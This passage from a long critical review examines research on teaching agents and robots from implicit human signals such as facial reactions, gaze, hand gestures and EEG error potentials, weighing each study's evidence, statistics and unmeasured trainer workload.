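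A system that detects only whether a trainer approves or disapproves would have this weakness even if it never made a mistake. Li and colleagues suggest predicting a number instead, so that a broad grin could count for more than a faint smile. They write in their abstract that this "would significantly improve the performance of agents", but they did not try it. The strength of an expression would have to match the strength of the approval, and people differ a lot in how expressive they are.

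The mushrooms also make the score a doubtful measure of learning. If a child wants Mario to collect mushrooms and he does, she has trained him well, but the score falls. An agent that learned less from its trainer could have scored higher by continuing to run to the right. The same problem affects the comparisons between conditions, including the one for young girls.

A replay also differs from live training because the new agent learned from situations that an agent trained by keypress had got into, and the trainer's face showed her reaction to that earlier agent. An agent that learned live from misread faces would make mistakes that don't appear in the recordings. The trainer might correct them, which would make live training work better than the replay. Or the program might misclassify her exasperated laugh as approval and make the agent's behavior worse.

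### The keypress still supplied the timing

Every clip came with a keypress, so the program only had to classify it as approval or disapproval. Without the keypresses, a program limited to those two answers would often report a judgment the trainer hadn't made. A 15-minute session contains 450 two-second stretches. If she had no opinion during half of them, the program would report 225 false judgments.

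Li and colleagues had to leave out the recordings of 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum. They could do this because they were working with recordings, but a museum that used such a system to train agents live would have to handle these problems as they occurred.

The clips also poorly represent the times a camera is supposed to help, when trainers press few or no keys. Periods without keypresses yield no clips, and since trainers pressed keys more often early on, most clips must show people who were still giving plenty of feedback. Li and colleagues list as an open question whether expressions are useful to an agent when the trainer gives no keypress feedback. Their cameras filmed those periods, but without keypresses the researchers had no record of the trainer's judgment to compare with her face.

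## Learning from reactions that were not meant as teaching

The museum visitors knew they were training an agent, and all of them had keys to press. Cui and colleagues filmed people who had no keys and weren't asked to teach, but who stood to gain or lose money from an agent's behaviour. They didn't tell these people how a program would use the recordings, and they tested whether facial expressions alone could improve the agent. Roboticists have since worked on the related but simpler problem of detecting from people's faces and voices that a robot has made a mistake.

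### A hidden reward and two stages

Cui and colleagues call their problem learning from implicit human feedback. The reward function exists only in the mind of the person watching, and the agent has no access to it. It receives observations of the person instead, such as video frames of her face, which don't arrive in step with its actions. The probability of an observation *x* is

$$\Xi(x \mid s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\ldots;\,R^{\mathcal{H}})$$

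where the *s* and *a* terms are the states and actions so far, and *R*<sup>𝓗</sup> is the person's hidden reward function. The agent should collect as much reward as possible under that function, so it has to work backwards from the reactions to the rewards that would explain them.

Nobody knows what Ξ looks like for a real person. Cui and colleagues' framework, EMPATHIC (Evaluative MaPping for Affective Task-learning via Human Implicit Cues), deals with this in two stages. First, researchers choose a task whose rewards they know and give people a stake in it, so that what people want should match those rewards. They film the people and train a function, called a reaction mapping, to estimate rewards from their recorded reactions. Then a person watches an agent do a task whose rewards the program hasn't been given, and the mapping estimates them from that person's reactions.

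The mapping from facial expressions to rewards uses only information about the person, not the agent's state or action, so it could in principle work for any task that people react to in similar ways. A TAMER model trained on Tetris, by contrast, predicts feedback from columns and gaps, which makes it useless for driving.

### Paying people to care about a taxi

For the first stage, Cui and colleagues built Robotaxi, a driving game on an eight-by-eight grid. At each step, the taxi goes straight on, turns left or turns right. Picking up a passenger is worth +6, hitting a roadblock −1 and hitting a parked car −5. Everything else is worth 0.

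The researchers turned these rewards into money. They gave each of 17 observers, mostly computer science students, 12 dollars in poker chips. An observer spent 4 dollars to lease a taxi for each of three episodes, then gained 6 dollars for every passenger and lost 1 or 5 for every collision. The researchers added or removed chips after each episode and exchanged them for a gift card at the end. They told the observers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

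Several other details were meant to provoke reactions. Observers chose their taxi, although the choice affected only how it looked. The taxi headed for one randomly chosen kind of object at a time. At each step it had a 10 per cent chance of choosing again, so it sometimes turned away from a passenger it had almost reached. Because the three rewards add up to zero, a taxi that goes for all three kinds of object equally often earns about nothing.

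### From video to a belief about the rewards

The program processes the video in four steps:

1. For each of the 30 frames a second, free software called OpenFace measures the position of the head and the activity of individual facial movements, such as raising the eyebrows.
2. The program subtracts the head's usual position and calculates how fast the head is moving back and forth, which picks up nods and shakes.
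3. It merges neighbouring frames and keeps the highest value of each measurement, so that a brief frown isn't averaged away.
4. A neural network takes 13 merged frames, starting when the taxi hits something, and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards.

Two of the researchers had also watched the recordings without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, nod, head shake and eye-roll. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically after about a second and a half. Smiles were common but were not clearly linked to either. Reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, a far wider range than the 0.2 to 0.6 seconds that Knox and Stone allowed for a keypress in Mountain Car. The final network used only the part of this range after the event, because that worked best in the search for good settings.

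The program then has to combine many uncertain readings. It considers all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and holds a belief *b*(*m*), a probability, for each assignment *m*. When the taxi hits an object *o* and the observer reacts with *x*, the program updates every belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(m)=\frac{b(m)\,p(r_m(o)\mid x)}{\sum_{m'} b(m')\,p(r_{m'}(o)\mid x)}$$

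Here *r<sub>m</sub>*(*o*) is the reward that assignment *m* gives to the object, and *p* is the probability that the network gives to that reward.

Suppose all six assignments start out equally likely and the taxi picks up a passenger. The network outputs probabilities based on the observer's face: 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. Then the taxi hits a parked car, and the network outputs 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, in the same order.

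| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Belief at the start | After the passenger | After the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 17% | 15% | 19% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |

Both readings were very uncertain, yet they raised the probability of the correct assignment, in the first row, from 17 to 32 per cent, and the probability that passengers are the best objects from 33 to 57 per cent. The taxi now drives as if the most likely assignment were true.

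Observers reacted to −1 and −5 in much the same way, so the first two rows are hard to tell apart. When Cui and colleagues tested the method on recorded data with six different starting beliefs, it recovered the correct assignment from four of them. It did worst when the starting belief gave the second row a probability of 90 per cent. Confusing the two rows is fairly harmless in this game, since the taxi should chase passengers in either case.

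### How much the faces gave away

Cui and colleagues also tested whether people could do the mapping's job. Six of the authors each watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 observers, with the observer's face beside the game. Coloured patches hid what the objects were, so the authors had to work out from the face which kind was worth most and which least. Cui and colleagues scored each ranking with Kendall's rank correlation:

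$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* is the number in the wrong order. Three objects make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed scores (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Random guesses score 0 on average.

The six authors averaged 0.209, which means they ordered about 60 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best scored 0.569, or 78 per cent, and was the only one clearly above chance after a correction for six tests. The worst did slightly worse than guessing. Cui and colleagues conclude from the best score that the reactions contain enough information to rank the objects. That seems right, but the six had designed the study, so ordinary viewers might well learn even less from the same faces.

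The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on episodes held out of training, one from each observer (p = 0.0024). It still did so without the gesture markings (p = 0.0207). But it had trained on other episodes from the same 17 people, so the test did not measure how well it works on new people.

The researchers also tried to train networks to predict other things from the face, including whether an action was the best one available and the action's advantage, which some learning algorithms assume a trainer's feedback expresses. On new data, none of these predictions were better than always guessing the average. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the face hardly changes from one step to the next, while the correct answer may change completely.

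This failure weakens the case for replacing the keyboard. A trainer with keys can approve of a turn towards a passenger several steps before the taxi gets there. The mapping worked only when the taxi hit something, and the game supplied both the timing and the kind of object. In the museum experiment, the keypresses had supplied the timing.

### Live sessions and a sorting robot

Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues could not bring people into the laboratory to test live learning, so they asked ten friends to watch one episode each in the researchers' own homes. These observers were unpaid and had no practice at the game, though they were all new to the network.

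In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than a random policy would (p = 0.0134). In seven, the assignment that the program finally rated most probable was one that leads to the best driving, though it reached a high probability in only three. The result is unlikely to be luck, because a taxi that picked one kind of object to chase without using the facial reactions would choose passengers, and so make money, only about a third of the time.

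These sessions are the best evidence in the study because they used a live agent and unpaid participants who were not in the network's training data. They are also the least controlled. Friends of the researchers may have been unusually keen to watch and react, and ten episodes is a very small sample.

For the last test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects on a table. They earned 2 dollars when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 dollar when it put in anything else. Each observer saw seven of eight prerecorded movements. The researchers reused the network from Robotaxi to score how positive each moment of the video was, then averaged the scores for each movement across all observers. The resulting ranking correlated with the true ranking at 0.70 (p = 0.034).

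It is impressive that a network trained on reactions to a taxi game worked at all for a robot arm. However, the same people took part in both tasks, and averaging across them removed much of the noise in individual faces. A robot that sorts one person's recycling can't average her reactions with those of 13 others. It also can't work out from a single score for a whole movement which part went wrong.

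### What "no cost" leaves out

Cui and colleagues repeat their "no cost" claim in a shorter paper, *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They argue that people react to agents anyway, so recording the reactions adds no work.

That argument applies to the reaction but not to the watching and judging that lead to it. Cui and colleagues didn't measure how demanding these were, either with a second task or by asking the observers to rate their effort. The observers sat alone in a room with nothing else to do, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the observers focused on the agent, which people with their own work to do often won't.

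Learning from reactions may add almost no work for someone who would be watching anyway, such as a passenger in a self-driving taxi. If a person watches only so that the agent can learn, all the time and attention she gives it count as part of her workload. That workload might be lower than with keys, but the study had no group that used keys for comparison.

The money at stake also matters. Observers lost 5 dollars when the agent hit a parked car, which would make most people wince, whereas people rarely lose money when an agent misplaces a Tetris piece. The live sessions suggest that people also react without payment, but the researchers did not compare paid and unpaid observers under the same conditions. They suspect that the lack of payment made the live results worse.

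### Detecting robot errors in the faces of strangers

Detecting whether a robot has just made a mistake is easier than ranking rewards. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) studied whether a robot could detect its mistakes from the reactions of bystanders, people who happen to be nearby but don't intend to interact with it. They used webcams to record people watching videos of robots and humans failing, and reported that their program, BADNet, was very good at detecting the reactions.

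Later results on the same recordings are much worse. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to tell from a person's face whether the person was watching one of 40 videos with a failure or one of 6 without. The organisers trained a BADNet model on 36 people and tested it on 9 others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the two kinds of video, was 50.4 per cent, while random guessing would get 50. The model mostly answered "failure", which was the correct answer for 87 per cent of the clips.

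The competition's other task concerned reactions before an event. Twenty-nine people watched short videos that stopped before the outcome and said whether things would end well or badly. A program then had to predict each person's answer from about two seconds of their face. Parreira and colleagues score this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen "badly" clip higher than a randomly chosen "well" clip. Guessing gives 0.5, and the organisers' program reached 0.564. Three teams submitted valid programs, and each beat the organisers' on at least one task, but the organisers' programs were barely better than guessing.

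Much of the gap between the 2023 and 2026 results probably comes from whether the programs were tested on people they had seen in training. For *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used neckband cameras to film 25 people from below as they watched 30 videos in a laboratory. The best program was right 65.8 per cent of the time about people it had never seen, compared with about 58 per cent for always answering "no failure". When it was trained on 5 per cent of one person's recordings and tested on the rest, it was right 84.7 per cent of the time.

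The five per cent used for personal training is only about 15 seconds of video, but the researchers picked those seconds at random from the same videos they used for testing. A test moment could therefore come a fraction of a second after a training moment, with the head and face in almost the same position, and the program may have partly recognised the moment instead of the reaction. Training on some videos and testing on others would show how much of the gain is real. Somebody also has to label which of those 15 seconds show reactions to failures, and in everyday use that would probably mean asking the person.

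### Noticing a mistake without showing it

In all of these video experiments except the one with predictions, the researchers decided what counted as a failure. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) let the participants decide. Forty people each had six conversations with a robot head that explained recipes. The script made the robot interrupt, say too much, say too little or make irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. They reported mistakes in 27 per cent of about 2,600 exchanges.

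None of the programs that Janssens and colleagues tried could predict button presses from people's faces, and the best had an AUC of 0.48. The method itself was sound enough to reach 0.78 on short internet clips in which people looked obviously confused or neutral. Human judges did no better with the conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 of them without sound and were right 56 per cent of the time, whereas answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The judges agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance.

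Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a mistake without visibly reacting. If that holds more widely, better software won't help. They also suggest that the button may have made people less expressive by giving them another way to complain. In that case, faces might be more informative without it. To test this, researchers could give a button to only half the participants, then play everyone a recording and ask which remarks they had thought were mistakes.

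Other studies can miss silent disapproval because of how they define an error. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) gave competitors data from nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and a robot or voice assistant. Observers marked 414 errors, judged by how the robot was designed to behave, and noted that users did not react to all of them. They also marked 224 errors "from the user perspective", meaning moments when the user visibly or audibly tried to correct the robot. A program trained on those 224 moments would have no examples of a user who was dissatisfied but did not try to correct the robot.

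### A robot that checks with a question

The face-based error detector in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) missed errors when people did not react, and constantly gave false alarms for people who reacted to everything the robot did. It also couldn't distinguish reactions to good actions from reactions to errors, a distinction a trainer makes by choosing between two keys.

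In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025), the same three researchers avoided these problems by having the robot check with people when their reactions suggested an error. A robot arm worked live with people on two tasks while a program monitored their faces and speech. If more than half of the last four seconds of facial movement looked like a reaction to an error, and the robot was moving or had just stopped, it paused and asked a question such as whether everything was going according to plan. People could also report errors in their own words at any time. A comparison group worked with a robot that relied only on these reports. Each group had 14 people.

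The robot with the detector caught every error, but usually from cues other than people's faces. In the assembly task, where it handed people pipes to build a bench, 38.5 per cent of detections began with an implicit signal, and 60 per cent of those signals came from the face. The face therefore accounted for about 23 per cent of all detections. Most of the rest came from people telling the robot what was wrong.

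The detector cut the average delay in the assembly task from 11.22 to 8.98 seconds, and people were more satisfied with how the robot handled errors. They mostly didn't mind its questions, even unnecessary ones. But each question interrupts the person and needs a deliberate answer, so the system still relies on explicit feedback to resolve uncertain implicit cues. That is workable for a robot that asks a few questions an hour, but not for a Mountain Car agent that acts every 150 milliseconds.

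### People with something else to do

Implicit cues would be most useful when a person is busy with something else and the agent can learn from her occasional frowns. In nearly all of the experiments, however, people watched a screen or a robot and had little else to do. The best evidence about distracted people comes from *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a coffee-making robot arm that was left in a university hallway for about three weeks. The study analysed 39 visits by 49 people, alone or in groups, during which the robot made 43 errors, such as brewing without a capsule.

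People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. That sounds ideal, but many of the reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong.

| Behaviour | Share of errors that drew it | Share of visits with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
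| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because a visit lasted more than five minutes and a first reaction to an error lasted only about nine seconds. Smiles may therefore have been more frequent around errors than at other times. That would make them even less reliable as a sign of approval, and a program that counted them as approval would reward the robot for most of its errors. Grimaces and shocked expressions are much better signs that something is wrong, but each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the errors.

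Reactions were also slow, starting on average 18.81 seconds after a person could first have noticed the error. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. A program with a window of a few seconds, like the one for Robotaxi, would still miss late reactions or link them to whatever the robot was doing by then.

People's attention also faded. Of those who came back, 43 per cent looked at their phones, read the consent forms or walked off while the robot worked. People in groups talked to each other a great deal and explained what had gone wrong for 96 per cent of errors. People on their own, as trainers usually are, did so for 15 per cent.

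Stiber and colleagues did not run a detector in the hallway, so their study shows how people behave when they are free to ignore a robot but does not measure how far accuracy would fall. The 2025 experiment with the question-asking robot hints at how attention might affect detection. In the assembly task, people were building a bench and did not always look at the robot, while in the packing task they were idle as it worked. The face accounted for about 46 per cent of detections in the packing task, twice the share in the assembly task, although the program had learned from faces recorded during assembly. The average delay was also shorter in the packing task, at 4.78 seconds. Stiber and colleagues reasonably draw no conclusion from this, because the tasks also differed in other ways, including the kinds of error.

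A proper test would have the same people watch the same agent with and without another task, such as sorting papers, and compare how well a program reads their faces. If the other task were one that researchers can time, such as responding to tones, the test would also provide the measurement of load that the claim of "no cost" still lacks.

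## Gaze, gestures and brain signals as feedback

Janssens and colleagues found that people can notice a mistake without showing it. Some researchers have therefore looked for feedback in eye movements and the brain's electrical activity, which don't depend on a visible reaction. Others have used hand gestures, which are easier for a program to read than faces but usually have to be made on purpose by the trainer.

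### Gaze as a pointer

An eye tracker uses images of a person's eyes to estimate where she is looking. Her gaze shows what she is paying attention to, but not whether she approves of it. A trainer may stare at a Tetris piece because it has ruined the game or because it has just cleared four lines.

Gaze can still help with credit assignment if the trainer also presses a key. Suppose a robot moves both its arms at once and the trainer presses the disapproval key. Knox and Stone's delay curve gives the two movements equal credit because they happened at the same time. A program with an eye tracker could multiply each movement's credit *c* by *g*, the share of the time that the trainer spent looking at it, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

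$$c_i'=\frac{c_i\,g_i}{\sum_j c_j\,g_j}$$

If she spent 80 per cent of the time looking at the left arm and the rest looking at the right, the left arm's credit rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The rule would assign blame to the wrong arm if she saw the mistake out of the corner of her eye.

Gaze could also help a program interpret the trainer's silence, which TAMER ignores. An eye tracker can detect when the trainer looks away, though a trainer who faces the screen may still not be following the game.

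Most experiments have used gaze in imitation learning, where an agent copies a person's demonstrations instead of learning from her ratings. Ruohan Zhang, Akanksha Saran and their colleagues did early work of this kind with people playing Atari games. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) describes three common methods:

- The program masks or crops the image so that the agent sees mainly the parts a person would look at.
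- The agent learns to predict the person's gaze along with her next action.
- During training, the program penalises the agent for attending to places that the person ignored.

In outline, the penalty method minimises

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{gaze}}$$

where the first term measures how badly the agent copies the person's actions, the second measures how far its attention departs from her gaze, and λ sets how much the gaze counts. *GazeAct* (2026) tested several values of λ on robots that learned from people steering by remote control. With λ at 0.001, the robots did better on every task than robots trained without gaze, but with λ at 10 they did worse. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a success rate of 82.2 per cent at 0.01, about the same as without gaze, and 41.6 per cent at 10. People sometimes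 look at things that don't matter for the task, so an agent that copies their gaze too closely learns to attend to the wrong things.

*GazeAct* also replaced the recorded gaze with artificial versions, such as one that always pointed to the middle of the image. These helped on some tasks, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so human gaze evidently carries useful information about a task. Using gaze doesn't reduce the teaching a person has to do, though, because she still has to steer the robot, and people in Koppol and colleagues' spacecraft task reacted more slowly when steering than when giving a thumbs up or down.

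### Guessing a preference from the eyes

Other researchers have tried to infer which of two options people prefer by recording their gaze as they choose. Labellers make such choices to train a reward model, a program that learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. A company can then use those scores to train a language model.

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people choose between pairs of computer-generated images by pressing a key. People looked at both images about equally until roughly a second before they pressed the key, when their gaze shifted towards the one they chose. They chose the image they had looked at last in 76 per cent of cases.

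By then, however, the person has nearly decided and is about to press the key, so reading her choice from her eyes saves her almost no effort. The program also needs the keypress to know which look was the last. Without the last look, the other measurements predicted the choice 68 per cent of the time. People looked only slightly longer at the chosen image, 2.30 seconds against 2.13.

Gaze gave some indication of how confident people were in their choices, which a key press does not. The number of times people looked back and forth between the images predicted with 66 per cent accuracy whether they would report high confidence, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. A reward model could give less weight to choices made after a lot of switching.

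When people read, long looks give the opposite result. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read and judged pairs of answers from a public collection. They spent slightly more time per word on the answers that the collection listed as rejected (*d* = 0.20). If the differences followed a normal distribution, the rejected answer would have the longer reading time per word in about 58 per cent of pairs.

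The labels behind that figure came from the people who built the collection, so it doesn't measure how well gaze predicts the reader's own verdict. But the difference was also small for answers the readers agreed on unanimously (*d* = 0.26). A long look may mean that someone likes a picture or is struggling with a sentence, so a program can't use the same rule for pictures and text.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried the idea outside the laboratory. Fifty-nine online workers questioned language models about topics of their choice and rated the answers, while a program recorded their mouse movements and estimated their gaze from their webcams. A reward model that used only the text was right 55 per cent of the time about which of two answers a worker preferred. A different kind of program, which had the mouse and gaze data, was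 right 64 per cent of the time.

By the formula used earlier for facial expressions, a reading that is right 64 per cent of the time carries about 0.06 bit, less than the weakest result from the museum. The 64 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the pairs on which they tested the program.

Leaving out the mouse data lowered the accuracy more than leaving out the gaze data, apparently because people have to scroll through long answers and their scrolling shows how far they read. Gaze mattered more for short answers. If most of the benefit comes from the mouse, a company could get that benefit without turning on anyone's camera.

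A cheaper approach is to predict people's gaze instead of recording it. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used a program that predicts how long people would spend looking at each word, and gave its predictions to a reward model along with the text. In the best case, the reward model's accuracy rose from 53.3 to 62.4 per cent on one collection of answers and from 65.5 to 71.5 per cent on another.

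This is sometimes called implicit feedback, but the program calculates the predictions from the text alone, so they don't include anyone's reaction to the answer. They may help a reward model process the text, but they can't replace a labeller's judgement. For answers on which readers were unanimous, the later *OASST-ETC Dataset* found a significant difference in recorded reading times between preferred and rejected answers, but not in predicted times.

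### A thumb over a sensor

*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) adapted Veeriah and colleagues' grip task to hand gestures. A simulated arm had to choose one of four grips for a small or a large object. The user held a hand over a Leap Motion controller, a sensor that tracks hands in the air, and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. The user could also press the space bar to punish the agent and send the arm back to change its grip.

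The thumb did not count as a reward. The program included it in the state, next to the current grip, and the agent learned what it meant from the space bar. The learning rule was SARSA, a standard method that moves the estimated value *Q* of an action towards the reward plus the value of the next action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

In the experiment, α was 0.5 and γ was 1. Suppose each press of the space bar gives a reward of −1 and all values start at 0. The arm moves forward with the thumb down, and the user presses the space bar to punish it. If the next action's value is still 0, the value of "move forward with the thumb down" falls to −0.5, then to −0.75 after a second punishment. The value of moving forward with the thumb up stays at 0. The agent therefore learns to change its grip until the thumb is up, and the user needs to press the space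 bar less and less often.

The agent that could see the thumb needed about half as many presses as the one that could not. This comparison overstates the thumb's benefit, because the second agent knew only its current grip and not the object's size, so it could not have learned which grip suited which object. A third agent that knew the size and ignored the thumb needed about as few presses as the one that could see the thumb.

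The experiment apparently had only one user, who trained each agent for three runs of 15 attempts. Alonso writes that explicit feedback carries the heaviest cognitive burden but did not measure that burden. Counting presses also omits the work of holding a hand over the sensor and turning the hand at the right time. The program treated every hand position other than a thumbs up as a thumbs down, so resting the hand counted as disapproval. For someone with a prosthetic arm, the method would also occupy the other hand.

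The gesture is explicit feedback by the definition used here, though Alonso calls it implicit. The user makes it to tell the agent something, and the program could have used two keys instead. A gesture is implicit if the person would have made it anyway, such as throwing up her hands when a robot drops a glass.

A spontaneous gesture can become a deliberate one. If a robot stops whenever its owner throws up her hands, she will probably notice and start doing it on purpose. The gesture would then be a more reliable signal, but she would have to remember to use it. A program that learned from her early, spontaneous gestures might also misread the later ones, which could be larger and start sooner.

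### From an error signal to a reward

An error-related potential is a change in the brain's electrical activity shortly after a person notices an error. Electrodes on the scalp can record it as part of an electroencephalogram (EEG). The response is involuntary, so it counts as an implicit cue. But the electrodes also pick up unrelated activity, so a program called a decoder has to estimate whether a recording contains the response.

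Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned the decoder's estimate into a reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting any of four obstacles. If *p* is the probability that the viewer's brain has responded to an error, the total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,(1-p)$$

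Here *r*<sub>task</sub> is a programmed reward for completing the task, with a penalty for collisions, and α sets how much the brain signal counts. The brain signal therefore supplements the programmed reward rather than replacing it. If the decoder is fairly sure of an error and gives *p* = 0.8, the brain signal contributes 0.2 before weighting. If *p* is 0.1, it contributes 0.9.

The recordings came from 12 people who each wore 32 electrodes while watching a real robot, in an experiment that Ehrlich and Cheng published in 2019. Kim and colleagues cut the recordings into two-second pieces and trained a decoder for each person on the other 11 people's data. Most of the decoders were right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and a few were barely better than chance. If errors and correct actions were equally common, accuracies of 70 to 90 per cent would correspond to between 0.12 and 0.53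 bit per reading, so the best decoders would exceed the best result from the museum.

The researchers compared three rewards over 150,000 time steps, repeating the training five times for each of the 12 people. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm completed the task.

| Reward | First third of training | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only ("sparse") | 0% | 1% | 0% |
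| Task reward and brain signal | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Task reward and closeness to an ideal path ("dense") | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The brain signal greatly helped the agent with a task it otherwise never learned. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to that of the hand-designed reward, but a gap of 15 percentage points is substantial. They give no statistical test, and success varied widely in both cases, with standard deviations of 39 and 45 points.

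A bigger problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings of people watching another robot, and they don't explain how they matched these to the arm's actions. The results suggest the recordings were matched somehow, since unrelated feedback could hardly have taught the arm so much. But matching them would require deciding which of the arm's actions were errors, and a program that can do that could reward the arm without the recordings.

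The experiment shows that a robot can learn from feedback with as many errors as a brain decoder makes, but it can't show that a live viewer's brain would respond to the right actions. Kim and colleagues say that the signals let the arm learn how far people like it to stay from obstacles, but those people had never seen the arm near an obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) is a master's thesis that reports the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

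Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, reused the same 12 people's recordings for a similar task with longer training. They centred the reward, using 0.5 − *p*, so that a probable error counts against the arm. If *p* is 0.8, the reward is −0.3. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts with the task reward alone. With the brain signal, success depended on its weight:

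| Weight α | Success | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Kim, Shin and Jang conclude that low and moderate weights reduce collisions, but their figures show more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal. At 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, possibly because it had become too cautious. In the earlier experiment, which tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the highest worked best.

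The change in the formula probably doesn't explain this disagreement. It subtracts half of α from the reward at every step, so it doesn't affect which behaviour earns the most when all attempts last equally long. The tasks and the length of training differed, and because results varied so much between runs, some of the differences may be due to chance. Until someone works out why the results disagree, a designer would have to find a suitable weight for each new task by trial and error.

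Live viewers would raise other difficulties. Both formulas treat the absence of an error response as a good sign. If the viewer looks away, an accurate decoder detects no error response, and the arm gets nearly the full reward for whatever it does. The decoder also needs the time of each event. In the recordings, each two-second piece started at a known event, but a Mountain Car agent takes 13 actions in two seconds, and the viewer's responses to them would overlap. Other researchers have recorded people watching an agent play, so researchers could test these problems live.

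Another method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), shines light through the scalp to measure changes in the blood's oxygen content. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond to brain activity, so fNIRS is better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single action. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* used fNIRS to record brain signals from people watching agents.

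### How the signals compare

None of the implicit signals gives the program all the information that a keypress does.

| Signal | Favourable or not | Timing | Target | Equipment | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | Often ambiguous | From seconds before an event to seconds after | Not shown | Camera | Better with examples from the same person |
| Gaze | Not shown directly | Continuous, but the moment of judgement is unclear | Often shown | Webcam or eye tracker | Usually every session |
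| Thumb gesture | Shown | When the hand turns | Not shown | Hand sensor | Same angle for everyone |
| Error-related potential | Errors only | Shortly after a known event | Known only if the program knows the event | Electrodes on the scalp | Decoder needs labelled recordings, if only from other people |

Gaze can show what the trainer was looking at, and error-related potentials can show whether something seemed wrong to them. A system that used both might not need key presses, but the trainer would have to wear electrodes and sit in front of an eye tracker.

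Eye trackers also need regular calibration and accuracy checks. Papadopoulos and colleagues had people look at nine points at the start and checked the accuracy again before each half of the experiment. The average error was 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is accurate enough to tell which of two pictures someone is looking at, but not always which of two lines of text. In the reading experiment, people looked at a cross before every answer so that the researchers could correct the measurements. Chang and colleagues' workers had to calibrate their webcams in each session and keep their heads inside a box on the screen.

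None of these studies of gaze, gestures or error-related potentials measured how much work the person had to do with the equipment on. Kim, Shin and Lee write that button presses "impose substantial cognitive load", but they didn't test buttons or live viewers. The workload comparison in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* comes closest, but it had no group that used keys, so it can't show whether brain recording would make a trainer's job easier.

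A fair comparison should also count the preparation. Someone who trains an agent for ten minutes might prefer pressing two keys to wearing a cap of electrodes, even if the cap made the training itself slightly less demanding. The equipment makes more sense for people who can't easily press keys, or who already wear it for another reason.

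## Combining implicit cues with explicit feedback, and the costs that remain

A designer can combine explicit feedback from a keyboard with implicit cues from a camera. The implicit cues can replace some or all of the trainer's manual ratings, or give the program additional information, and each use needs different evidence.

- *Full replacement.* The trainer gives no explicit feedback, as in Cui and colleagues' taxi game. The agent has to learn about as well as it would have from the same person with two keys.
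- *Partial replacement.* The trainer presses some keys and the cues take over the rest. She should need fewer presses to get an equally good agent, and producing the cues should cost her less than the presses she saves.
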